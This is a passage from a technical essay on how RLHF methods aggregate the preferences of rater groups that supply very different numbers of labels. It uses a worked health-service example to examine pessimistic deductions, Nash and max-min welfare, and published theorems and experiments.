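The extra weight helps older patients only if they prefer B. If they valued the two responses equally and labelled each one 20 times, sampling error alone would produce a lead of 0.15 or more for B about one time in five. The Nash rule would then make younger patients worse off to satisfy a preference that older patients don't have.

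The switch is abrupt because the service must give everyone the same response. Zhong and colleagues impose the same restriction in their reward-based algorithm. If the service could alternate between A and B, and the Nash rule multiplied the groups' average rewards, the best policy would give A 67% of the time with no deduction and 17% of the time with 0.15 deducted from both.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use a related transform to train language models. They score a response by the logarithm of the probability that raters would prefer it to a reference response, then add these logarithms across properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding them across groups instead gives the Nash rule applied to shares, as in the table.

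One of their examples compares two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and the second with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities favours the first response, making it 1.8 times as likely as the second if the starting model produces both equally often. If the two properties stand for two groups' preferences, the log transform stops one group's enthusiasm from making up for another's dislike.

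This transform weights a small gain on the Bradley–Terry scale by the share of the group that still prefers the reference. For A, that share is 0.2 among younger patients and 0.5 among older ones, which the deduction raises to 0.65. The weight cannot exceed 1, so a group with a very low estimated reward cannot dominate the score as it can when the weight is $1/r$.

### Why uncertainty can raise a group's weight

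Averaging the logarithm over a range of plausible rewards has a similar effect without an explicit subtraction. In the earlier case, the older patients' reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, which lowers their score to that of a known reward of 0.592. A small gain has a weight of 2 if the reward is 0.5 and 1.43 if it is 0.7, which averages to 1.71, compared with 1.67 at a known reward of 0.6. The average of $1/r$ always exceeds 1 divided by the average of $r$ because $1/r$ is convex.

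Economists call this property prudence. Miles Kimball introduced the term in his 1990 article *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* to explain why people save more when their future income is uncertain. They might turn out to be poor, so an extra pound in the future is worth more to them on average. Prudence is distinct from risk aversion, which is about how much uncertainty lowers the score. Kimball's measure is $-f'''/f''$, and uncertainty raises a group's weight by about as much as a certain loss of

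$$\frac{s^2}{2} \cdot \frac{-f'''(r)}{f''(r)}$$

would. For the logarithm this is $s^2/r$, twice the deduction from the score. With an estimate of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.1, older patients have the score of a group at 0.592 and the weight of a group at 0.583.

Prudence can change the choice between A and B. Suppose each of the older patients' rewards is equally likely to be 0.2 above or 0.2 below its estimate. Their average rewards are still 0.5 for A and 0.65 for B, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to scoring A at 0.458 and B at 0.618. The products are then 0.367 for A and 0.371 for B, so the Nash rule selects B. With a range of 0.1 either way, the rule would still select A. The older patients' weight then rises by only a few percent, which changes the choice only when the options are nearly tied.

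The extra weight applies to gains that the group would get whichever reward is correct. Suppose the older patients' reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and a change would add 0.02 only if it is 0.7. The average gain is 0.01, which raises the average logarithm by 0.014. A certain gain of 0.01 from a known reward of 0.6 would raise it by 0.017. Uncertainty about who benefits from a response can therefore work against a group even when the function is prudent.

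Some concave functions are not prudent. A quadratic has a third derivative of zero, so uncertainty lowers a group's score without changing its weight. The transform that Wang and colleagues use is prudent only when most of the group prefers the response to the reference. When most of the group prefers the reference, uncertainty lowers both the group's score and its weight. For example, if a group's Bradley–Terry reward relative to the reference is equally likely to be 0 or −2, its average weight is 0.69, compared with 0.73 if the reward is known to be −1.

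Summing Hahami and colleagues' effective reward across groups gives no extra weight either, because adding a constant to a group's rewards raises its effective reward by exactly that constant.

### Options that a group has labelled and options that it likes

A designer might give each group equal weight and add up the lower confidence bounds. For a response $y$, the score is

$$\sum_g \big[r_g(y) - c\,s_g(y)\big] = \sum_g r_g(y) - c\sum_g s_g(y)$$

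The younger patients' standard errors are close to zero for almost every response, so nearly all of the second term comes from the older patients' standard errors. The term is smallest for the responses that older patients have labelled most often.

Suppose younger patients value two other responses, C and D, equally. In the 25 labels from older patients, they choose C over the standard answer in 3 of 4 comparisons and D over it in 12 of 21. The estimates are 0.75 for C and 0.57 for D, so a plain sum selects C. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.32 for C and 0.36 for D, so the pessimistic sum selects D. Four labels are weak evidence, and avoiding C may be wise, but the selection changed because older patients were asked about C less often than about D.

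That usually depends on the starting model. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers sample pairs of responses from the starting model and ask raters to choose between them. If this model rarely opens with a recommendation, few labels will cover such answers, even if older patients would like them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) explain in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that pessimism "discounts actions that are less represented in the observed dataset". This guards against error, but when there are several groups of raters, it can also favour the starting model's usual answers over what a group with little preference data wants.

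Zhong and colleagues' second algorithm does not assume that preferences come from rewards, and the group with the fewest labels directly determines its deduction. For each pair of responses, the algorithm averages the groups' preference margins on a scale from −1 to 1, then subtracts an amount based on the smallest number of labels that any group has for that pair. With two groups, one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the deduction is 0.08 if the smallest number is 2,500 and 0.76 if it is 25. If it is 0 or 1, the deduction is 3.8, nearly twice the length of the scale, even if younger patients have provided thousands of labels.

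### How max-min picks out the noisiest group

A group-wide deduction can only move max-min towards the sparse group's preferences. In the first row of the table, younger patients have the lower score for B. Once the deduction leaves older patients with the lower score for both responses, max-min follows their ranking.

d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a close relative of this rule, leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest group. They call it a dictatorship of a rank: whoever is in the lowest position gets their way, even if everyone better off disagrees. When the rewards are estimates, measurement error partly determines who occupies that position.

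Suppose ten groups all have a true reward of 0.6. Nine have standard errors of 0.01, and one has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the noisy group has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 6% for each of the others. In those cases, its estimate averages about 0.51, so it appears to need serious help.

With only two groups, the same error can make the better-off group look worse off. If older patients' true reward is 0.65 and younger patients' is 0.6, older patients will have the lower estimate in about 31% of datasets. If the service subtracts two standard errors from each group's estimate before taking the minimum, that figure rises to about 90%, so max-min will nearly always treat older patients as the worst-off group even though they are not. This gives older patients more influence, but that influence depends on the least reliable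 estimates in the dataset. If the deductions are uneven, as in the third row of the table, max-min may follow a ranking that differs from older patients' actual ranking.

Noise also exaggerates the gaps between groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that all the common measures they examined of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstate the differences on average, especially when some groups are small. They show that the expected observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. If younger and older patients both have a true reward of 0.6, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.1, their rewards will appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

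On a dataset of American adults' incomes, Lum and colleagues found statistically significant differences with the usual measures but none after correcting for this error. They warn that trying to fix a difference that does not exist may make the model worse for every group. They also object to the common practice of dropping small groups from the analysis, since it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

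Which group is worst off can be unstable in real data too. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines how prompts affect a model's accuracy for its worst group. One test uses CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that mention different identities. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the group that originally came last stayed last in fewer than half of the samples. Four of the eight identities came last under at least one prompt. Two prompts' worst-group scores may therefore come from different groups, which makes the comparison noisier.

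Selecting a model by its estimated worst-group performance can make the worst group worse off. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares choosing a learning algorithm's settings by total error with choosing them by worst-group error. With 26,000 training examples per run, choosing by worst-group error reduced that error. With 260 examples, it was unreliable and sometimes led to a higher worst-group error than choosing by total error. The paper attributes this unreliability to the high variance of worst-group error.

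### How the zero point can change the answer

Subtracting 0.15 from all of a group's rewards is equivalent to raising the zero point of its reward scale by 0.15. A designer could therefore create or cancel the extra influence in the second row of the table just by choosing a different zero point.

Using shares instead of Bradley–Terry rewards does not avoid the problem, because the shares depend on the standard answer. Suppose the service switches to a new standard answer that younger patients like as much as the old one, but whose Bradley–Terry reward for older patients is lower by 1. Older patients would then choose A over the standard 73% of the time and B 83% of the time. Max-min would select A, because its lowest share in either group is 73%, compared with 60% for B, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If the new standard's reward for older patients were instead higher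 by 1, they would choose A over it 27% of the time and B 41% of the time. Max-min would then select B, and so would Nash, which chose A under the original standard.

Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transform of Bradley–Terry rewards has this sensitivity, so they choose the reference deliberately. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their estimated rewards. Using a percentile separately for each group would give every group a comparable starting point, but noise would distort it. Independent errors spread out the estimated rewards, which raises the 85th percentile. If the errors were as large as the true variation between responses, and both were bell-shaped, the reference would be too high by about 0.4 of a standard deviation of the true rewards.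 This excess would act as a group-wide deduction and give the sparse group extra weight under Nash.

The choice of which option's reward to set to zero can also determine which option's reward is reduced for uncertainty. Suppose 15 of 25 older patients choose B over A in a direct comparison. The Bradley–Terry gap and its standard error are both about 0.4, and the service subtracts two standard errors. If it sets A's reward to zero, A has no uncertainty and the whole deduction is taken from B, so older patients appear to prefer A by 0.4. If it sets B's reward to zero, the whole deduction is taken from A, and they appear to prefer B by 1.2. Ahmed and colleagues require the rewards to average zero. With two options, this means the same amount is subtracted from both, which leaves B ahead by 0.4.

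The same 25 labels can therefore count for B, count against it or count at face value, depending on a convention that the Bradley–Terry model does not specify. Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty from an adjustable reference point and suggest setting it to the features that occur most often in the data. Younger patients provided 99% of the labels in the health service's pooled data, so the response that gets no deduction will probably be one that appeared often in their comparisons.

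## Theorems on learning one policy from groups with unequal data

So far we have chosen the deductions by hand. When a method calculates them from the labels, researchers can often prove a limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best policy. Several of these theorems cover groups with different amounts of data, and in most of them the group with the least informative labels determines the limit for all groups.

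### What pessimism guarantees for one group

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the loss from learning on a fixed dataset to three sources. The optimiser may fail to find the policy with the highest estimated reward, the data may contain too little information about the best policy (intrinsic uncertainty), or a poor option may look good by chance (spurious correlation). Pessimism removes the loss from spurious correlation if the penalty on every option is at least as large as the error in its estimate. The remaining loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. For problems that are linear in known features, the paper proves that no method can have a much smaller worst-case loss, except by factors that grow with the number of features and decision steps.

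In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to preference labels. With $d$ features and $n$ labels, and ignoring constants, the loss is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. The coverage term $C$ is larger when the labels tell us less about the best policy.

Jiang and Xie's three-step argument also works if we replace the best policy with any other. So even if the best policy has poor coverage, a pessimistic method does nearly as well as any policy with good coverage. In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) prove such a guarantee for a learner who makes repeated choices but sees only the rewards of options that another policy picked. Suppose that policy picks three options 60%, 39% and 1% of the time over 2,500 rounds. If we tune the method to the relevant level of coverage, their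 bound on the average shortfall per round is 0.04 relative to always picking the first option, and 0.30 relative to always picking the third. For older patients, the guarantee is likewise strong relative to policies that choose answers these patients have labelled often, and weak relative to policies that choose other answers.

Gabbianelli and colleagues report a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that pessimism is only one of many rules with the best possible worst-case performance, up to constants. Suppose we know that one response has a reward of 0.6, while our estimate for another has a standard error of 0.1. To choose between them, a pessimist subtracts two standard errors from the second estimate, an optimist adds two, and a third designer uses it unchanged. If the errors are normally distributed, the pessimist's average loss can reach about 0.105 when the second response is better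 by 0.17, and the optimist's can reach the same amount when it is worse by 0.17. The third designer's average loss never exceeds 0.017. All three maximum losses shrink in proportion to the standard error. Pessimism does better when there are many poorly measured options, since one of them is then likely to look good by chance.

Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism is optimal under a special objective that weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best policy's value. This makes a large loss more acceptable when the best policy is hard to evaluate. Nearly every policy is hard to evaluate for older patients, so the objective gives less weight to the losses they are most likely to suffer.

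### Extending the guarantee to several groups

Zhong and colleagues extend the guarantee to several groups that share one policy. Their reward-based method has four steps:

1. Fit all the groups' rewards together, on the assumption that every group's tastes combine the same $r$ underlying features in different proportions.
2. Draw a confidence set around each group's fitted rewards, wide enough that all the sets contain the true rewards with high probability.
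3. For each policy, find the lowest reward that each group's set allows. The sets are separate, and no welfare function falls when a group's reward rises, so the worst combination is simply every group's own worst case.
4. Combine these lowest rewards by averaging them, multiplying them or taking their minimum, then choose the policy with the highest result.

The third step amounts to computing a lower confidence bound for each group. The amount subtracted from the estimate is the radius of the confidence set multiplied by a measure of how little we can learn about the policy from the group's labels, so it usually differs between options.

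With $M$ groups and $n$ labels from each, the loss in welfare is at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

The proof takes the same approach as for one group. $C^*$ is the coverage term for whichever group's labels are least informative about the best policy. If groups supply different numbers of labels, Zhong and colleagues replace $n$ with the smallest of those numbers.

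For the health service, increasing the younger patients' labels from 2,500 to 250,000 would barely change this bound, while increasing the older patients' from 25 to 2,500 would cut it to about a tenth. More labels from younger patients might still reduce the actual error, because those labels help identify the underlying features that both groups share. But Zhong and colleagues prove that some dependence on the number of labels is unavoidable, since in the worst case every method loses at least a constant times $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$.

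The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$. With 4,096 features, each group would need many thousands of labels for the bound to apply. The theorem therefore covers groups that have less data than others, but it guarantees nothing for a group with 25 labels unless the model uses very few features.

The bound has the same form for all three welfare functions, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that choosing between them is mainly a question of values, not of how hard the rewards are to learn. For Nash welfare, this result depends on the constant they add to keep every reward well above zero. Without that constant, Nash welfare can require far more data, as Cousins's two-group example showed.

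They test the method on simulated data with 24 groups, three prompts and nine possible responses. The groups form three clusters of eight, and each cluster has its own favourite response. In every cluster, four groups supply $n$ labels each and four supply $2n$, with $n$ ranging from 150 to 3,000. At every sample size, the method loses less Nash welfare than any of three alternatives. Two alternatives fit one reward model to everyone, one weighting each label equally and the other weighting each group equally. Both keep a large loss however much data they receive, so equal weights don't solve the problem if the model doesn't account for which group made each choice. The third alternative fits every group separately, and its estimation error at $n = 150$ is 0.62, compared with 0.40 for the joint fit.

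This simulation provides little evidence about sparse groups. The largest imbalance is two to one, and every cluster contains groups of both sizes, so no set of tastes has few labels overall. The simulation also doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because none of the alternatives combines the joint fit with ordinary point estimates. The better results could come entirely from the shared features.

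### How the smallest count sets everyone's penalty

As noted earlier, Zhong and colleagues' second algorithm subtracts a penalty of 0.08 from the groups' average preference margin when the smallest count for a pair is 2,500 labels, and 0.76 when it is 25. The formula for the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4MSA^2/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of prompts, $A$ is the number of responses, and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of labels that any group has for that pair. With two groups, one prompt, three responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $2\log 1440$, or 14.5.

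If one group has 25 labels for a pair and the other has 2,500, and each group's labels are nearly evenly split, the standard error of the average margin is about 0.10. A penalty of 0.76 is more than seven times as large.

One of Zhong and colleagues' simulations illustrates what this does to the policy. One group prefers response 1 to response 2, the other prefers response 2 to response 1, and both like response 3 least. With equal weights, response 1 beats response 2 by an average margin of only 0.021 and response 3 by 0.28. The algorithm assigns a probability to each response to do as well as possible against the most damaging rival. The table shows the probabilities it would choose if its estimated margins were exactly right and only the penalty varied.

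| Fewest labels for each pair | Penalty | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| 250 | 0.24 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 36% | 35% | 29% |

As the penalty grows, the policy moves towards choosing at random, because a response always ties with itself and the algorithm deducts nothing for a tie. Choosing evenly among the three responses ensures that the policy ties with any rival response a third of the time. When the smaller group has supplied only 25 labels, the policy gives both groups their least favourite response 10% of the time, even if the other group has supplied a million. Always giving response 2 would be better on average, even though it is the wrong choice. The smaller group would need about 33,000 labels for each pair before the algorithm always chose response 1. Compared with always giving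 response 1, the policy with 25 labels lowers the average reward of the group that prefers response 1 from 1 to about 0.50 and raises the other group's from 0.20 to about 0.53, so the total falls from 1.20 to 1.04. The penalty depends only on the smaller label count, so these changes are the same whichever group supplied the 25 labels, and that group loses if it prefers response 1 but gains if it prefers response 2.

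In this simulation, one group supplied between 400 and 4,000 labels and the other supplied twice as many. A smaller penalty would have been enough. The penalty was meant to cover the true margins in 95% of datasets, but it covered them in every dataset, and half the penalty covered them in at least 99.4%. The algorithm's loss still fell towards zero as the data grew. Pooling the labels gave the larger group twice the influence, so the pooled method settled on response 2.

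### Total loss and who bears it

Most of these theorems limit the loss in total welfare but not the loss to any particular group. Under the Nash rule, the best of the health service's three original policies was "Mixed", with rewards of 0.7 for younger patients and 0.3 for older ones. Zhong and colleagues measure Nash welfare by the geometric mean of the two groups' rewards, which is 0.46 for "Mixed" and 0.32 for "All options". A guarantee of Nash welfare within 0.15 of the best would therefore permit "All options", which cuts the older patients' reward from 0.3 to 0.1.

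They also prove that the learned policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy could raise one group's reward by much without lowering another's. "All options" meets this standard too, since both of the other policies are worse for younger patients. The max-min guarantee is more useful to the worst-off group because it limits how far the lowest reward can fall below the highest achievable minimum. But as with any use of max-min, the group it protects depends on where we set zero on each group's reward scale.

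Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, examine how a small increase in total loss can hide a larger transfer of loss between groups. They study prediction errors when two groups share one linear model, not preferences or pessimism. As a simple example of such a transfer, suppose the model has a single setting, whose ideal value is 0 for younger patients and 1 for older ones, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.5, which gives each group a loss of 0.25. If estimation error moves the setting to 0.6, the younger patients' loss rises to 0.36 and the older patients' falls to 0.16. The average rises by only 0.01, although each group's loss has changed by about 0.1.

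In general, an error of $e$ changes the loss of a group with ideal setting $\beta_g$ by

$$e^2 + 2e(\beta - \beta_g)$$

The second term has opposite signs for the two groups and cancels when we average them. Halving the error cuts the total loss to a quarter but only halves the transfer. Fallah and colleagues prove that when the groups have different ideals and the spread of their features is known, a group has a nearly even chance of gaining from estimation error in large samples.

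The group with fewer observations doesn't necessarily lose more on average. Both groups use the same model, so errors that come from either group's data affect both. If the two groups' features have the same known distribution, the expected increase in loss is the same for both, however unequal their samples. In a simulation with 15 features, samples of 50 and 30 produced roughly equal increases. Equal samples of 30 produced a larger increase for the group whose features varied more, because the same model error causes larger prediction errors for that group.

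These results apply most directly to a single reward model that the health service fits to everyone. The Bradley–Terry fit is a form of logistic regression, in which Fallah and colleagues find a similar transfer between groups. If each group had a separate reward function, errors from the older patients' 25 labels would enter only that group's estimated rewards and would affect younger patients only through the choice of policy.

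Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, finds that a designer is more likely to overfit to groups with little data, so a model can seem fair in training and still be systematically biased against those groups. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above because Cousins compares each group's apparent performance with its true performance. Even if estimation error harms both groups equally, the training data will understate the true loss more for the group with less data, because the model has partly fitted the noise in that group's few observations. The health service might therefore believe that it serves both groups equally well when it doesn't.

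Using lower bounds reduces this risk. Cousins points out that, in general, no unbiased estimate of welfare exists, so the designer can't average out the problem. But combining the groups' lower bounds gives a lower bound on welfare that holds, with high probability, for whichever policy the optimiser selects. The policy that maximises this bound is therefore unlikely to produce less welfare than the bound. It may still be the wrong policy for older patients if their lower bounds rank the options incorrectly.

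### Where the next label is worth most

Cousins estimates how much one more label from a group would tighten the bound on overall loss. Suppose group $i$ has $m_i$ labels, a weight of $w_i$ and a margin of error of $\varepsilon_i$. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so one more label reduces $\varepsilon_i$ by about $\varepsilon_i/(2m_i)$. The improvement in the overall bound is roughly

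$$\frac{\varepsilon_i w_i}{2m_i}\left(\frac{L_i}{L}\right)^{p-1}$$

where $L_i$ is the upper bound on the group's loss and $L$ is the upper bound on the overall loss. The exponent $p$ sets how much extra weight the welfare function gives to large losses, and $p = 1$ is the utilitarian case.

In the running example, the margins of error are 0.02 for younger patients and 0.20 for older ones. With equal weights and $p = 1$, one more label from an older patient is worth 1,000 times as much as one from a younger patient. The margins of error contribute a factor of 10 and the numbers of labels a factor of 100. If the service weighted the groups by their current shares of the labels, 99% and 1%, the ratio would be only about 10. The final factor matters when one group is clearly better off. If the older patients' upper bound were half the younger patients', raising $p$ from 1 to 3 would cut the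 equal-weight ratio from 1,000 to 250.

Cousins derives the formula for losses and notes that the same reasoning applies to rewards. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that the new label won't change the estimates. Equal samples aren't always best. In the extreme case where the designer cares only about the minimum reward and two groups have true rewards of 1 and 10, there is no benefit in measuring the second reward more precisely than to within 9.

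Fallah and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of observations between two groups. If the designer already knows how each group's features are distributed, their rule allocates observations roughly in proportion to the group's weight, the noise in its outcomes and the spread of its features. In a simulation, the rule assigned 73% of the observations to one group, and the best share was about 71%. Having to estimate the feature distributions as well adds an error that grows with the difference between the groups' ideal models. The best division then moves towards equal samples, even if one group has more weight. The researchers stress that a group's share of the sample and its weight in the objective are separate choices, so the service can oversample older patients without deciding that they matter more.

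Dividing the health service's 2,525 labels evenly would give each group about 1,262. Where Zhong and colleagues' bound applies, raising the smallest sample from 25 to 1,262 would make the bound about seven times smaller.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

All these guarantees assume that raters answer honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that pessimistic welfare maximisation gives raters a reason not to. In one of their examples, response A gives each of two raters a reward of ½, and response B gives the first rater ¾ and the second nothing. A has the higher total, 1 to ¾. But the first rater could claim to dislike the feature of A that the second rater values, which would lower the first rater's apparent reward for A to zero. B would then have the higher apparent total, ¾ to ½, so the first rater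 would gain ¼ and the second would lose ½.

In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that gives $k$ raters no reason to lie can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare.

They propose a compromise that takes the median of the raters' fitted weights on each feature, allowing for the uncertainty in each rater's fit, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Under an extra assumption about which policies are available, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

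$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's labels cover the policy about which they are least informative. Ordinary pessimism needs good coverage only of the best policy. Here coverage of every policy matters, since a lie could move the outcome almost anywhere. The limit is therefore loosest for raters with poor coverage. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that they would in fact gain more by lying.

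The limit on lost welfare also depends on the rater with the worst coverage, in this case coverage of the best policy, and using the median adds a factor of $k$. A minority's tastes can also have no effect on the median. If 60 of 100 raters put no weight on a feature and 40 put a weight of 1 on it, the average weight is 0.4 but the median is 0. The theorem includes a term for the distance between the median and the average. This term shrinks as the number of raters grows if their tastes are random draws from a suitably balanced range, but not if there is a lasting split like this one. If each patient were a separate rater, the 25 older patients could barely move a median taken over 2,525 people.

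### When few labels and the starting model work together

Jin and colleagues describe two overlapping families of safeguards for learning from fixed data. One keeps the policy close to options the data cover, and the other penalises options the data don't cover. Pessimistic RLHF often uses both, because developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. Zhong and colleagues omit the starting-point penalty from their main theorems and note that including it would add a term to their bound.

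Both safeguards can work against the same response. Suppose younger patients are indifferent between response E, which opens with a recommendation, and response F, which sets out every option. We know the younger patients' rewards exactly. Older patients value E at 0.8 and F at 0.5, and their estimates happen to be correct. If the service collects labels on responses that it samples from the starting model, a response that this model rarely gives will also have few labels. With $N$ labels from older patients, the standard error for E is roughly $0.5/\sqrt{N\pi_0(E)}$, where $\pi_0(E)$ is the starting model's probability of giving E. If the service adds the groups' rewards after subtracting two standard errors from the older patients' estimates, the trained model's odds of giving E over F are

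$$\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.3 - 2(s_E - s_F)}{\beta}\right)$$

A low $\pi_0(E)$ lowers these odds directly through the first factor, and again by raising $s_E$. The table shows how often the trained model gives E when $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Starting model gives E | No deduction | Deduction, 2,500 labels from older patients | Deduction, 25 labels from older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
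| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 80% | 35% |
| 4% | 46% | 27% | 0.03% |

When the starting model gives both responses equally often, the deductions cancel, even with 25 labels. When it gives E only 4% of the time, older patients label E once and F 24 times. Training without a deduction would raise the rate of E to 46%, but with the deduction E almost disappears, even though older patients prefer it. Halving $\beta$, which weakens the pull towards the starting model, would make E rarer still, because F has the higher score after the deductions.

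The service could avoid most of this by choosing which responses to ask about instead of sampling them from the starting model. If older patients labelled E 12 times and F 13 times, the trained model would give E 43% of the time, with the same total of 25 labels and the same deduction rule.

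## Experiments with language models and classifiers

In the last example, older patients lost out even though their reward estimates were correct, so the deduction caused all the harm. In real training, a group with few labels also has inaccurate estimates, which can harm it without any pessimism. To separate the two effects, researchers need to train the same models with and without a deduction. They have done this for image classifiers, where the deduction helped the smallest groups. The main language-model experiments on groups with few labels don't include that comparison.

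### A separate reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to each group, then trains the language model in steps, each of which aims to raise the reward of the group whose estimated reward is currently lowest. If the raters' groups are unrecorded, the method infers them by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its raters' labels, and repeating. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The method uses point estimates throughout and deducts nothing for uncertainty.

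The motivation was the failure of a single reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal numbers, one reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They also prove that when a group's preferences are distinctive enough, this mismatch remains no matter how many labels developers collect.

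They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the original model's according to each group's tastes. In three pairs of groups, the max-min model won 56–60% of comparisons for the second group, while models trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one mix won 45–46%. But the max-min model seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group, and single-reward models trained on equal numbers won 52–54%. The test used 50 prompts. If each prompt counts once, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the remaining advantage could be chance.

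A smaller test with GPT-2 did use unequal groups. Raters favoured positive film reviews in 80% of the labels and short ones in the other 20%. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. In this test one response can please everyone, unlike in the health service's choice between A and B.

### Learning shared features from everyone's labels

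Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with the smaller group providing smaller shares of the labels. Its score fell as its share fell, and nearly matched the larger group's only at a share of about 20%. They attribute this to the separate reward models, each of which learns only from its own group's labels.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, adds a layer of shared features to the reward model. All the labels help to train this layer, and each group then has its own weights on the features. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the confidence width around a group's estimated reward function is

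$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n_g}} \quad\text{(separate models)}, \qquad C'\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \quad\text{(shared features)}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of labels from group $g$, $n$ is the number from all groups, $d$ is the number of underlying features and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With separate models, the older patients' width would be ten times the younger patients'. With shared features, both groups would have the same width, about a tenth of the older patients' width under separate models if the constants are similar.

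The algorithm multiplies this width by a measure of how poorly the pooled comparisons cover a policy, then subtracts the result from every group's reward. Since the penalty is the same for every group, it can't change which group is lowest under a given policy. Older patients therefore lose the extra weight that max-min gives to a group with a larger deduction. But the penalty differs between policies, so it can change which policy is chosen. The penalty is smallest for policies whose responses resemble those in the pooled comparisons. In the health service's data, 99% of these comparisons came from younger patients.

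The shared width can't be right for every group. If older patients had supplied no labels, the service would have no information about how they weigh the shared features, yet the formula would give them the same narrow confidence set as everyone else. In their proof, Mukherjee and colleagues add up the errors that each group's fit makes on that group's own comparisons, then mistakenly treat the total as one group's error over all the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues' bound for a similar model keeps a term that shrinks only as the smallest group supplies more labels. A penalty based on the shared width would therefore understate the uncertainty about older patients.

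### Do flat preferences identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a way to identify the worst-off group. For each group, they consider the policy that would be best if training served that group alone, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This policy is more spread out (higher in entropy) when the group has only weak preferences among responses. Their lemma states that the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose own policy has the highest entropy, which means the group with the flattest preferences.

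A group with flatter preferences is not always worse off. Suppose older patients value responses A and B both at 0.8, while younger patients value A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. Older patients have flatter preferences, but they are better off whichever response the service chooses. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. They use a linear reward model to make the groups comparable, but a linear model also permits this example.

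The lemma is more reliable when every group's rewards average zero under the starting model and the groups broadly agree about which responses are better. A group with flatter preferences then gains less from any improvement, so it ends up with the lowest reward. Random labelling errors flatten a group's estimated preferences, so careless labelling can make a group look worst off. Max-min would then give the group extra weight because of these errors, whatever its true reward.

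Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to estimate how many labels are needed to identify the worst-off group. This number grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy between that group and the next closest group. Halving the difference multiplies the labels needed by about 16. The estimate depends on the lemma and the shared width, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that sampling error often determines which group looks worst off.

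### How scores changed with the share of labels

Mukherjee and colleagues created artificial groups with known preferences. In the film-review test, which used the IMDb dataset, the larger group wanted short reviews, while the smaller group put 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. In the GSM8K test, which used school maths problems, both groups put 20% of their weight on a correct answer. The larger group put the rest on brevity, and the smaller group put it on step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style. The response with the higher score always won the comparison, so these tests cover groups with few labels but not groups whose labels are inconsistent.

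| Test and smaller group's share | Smaller group, MaxMin | Smaller group, SharedRep | Larger group, MaxMin | Larger group, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| IMDb, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| GSM8K, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
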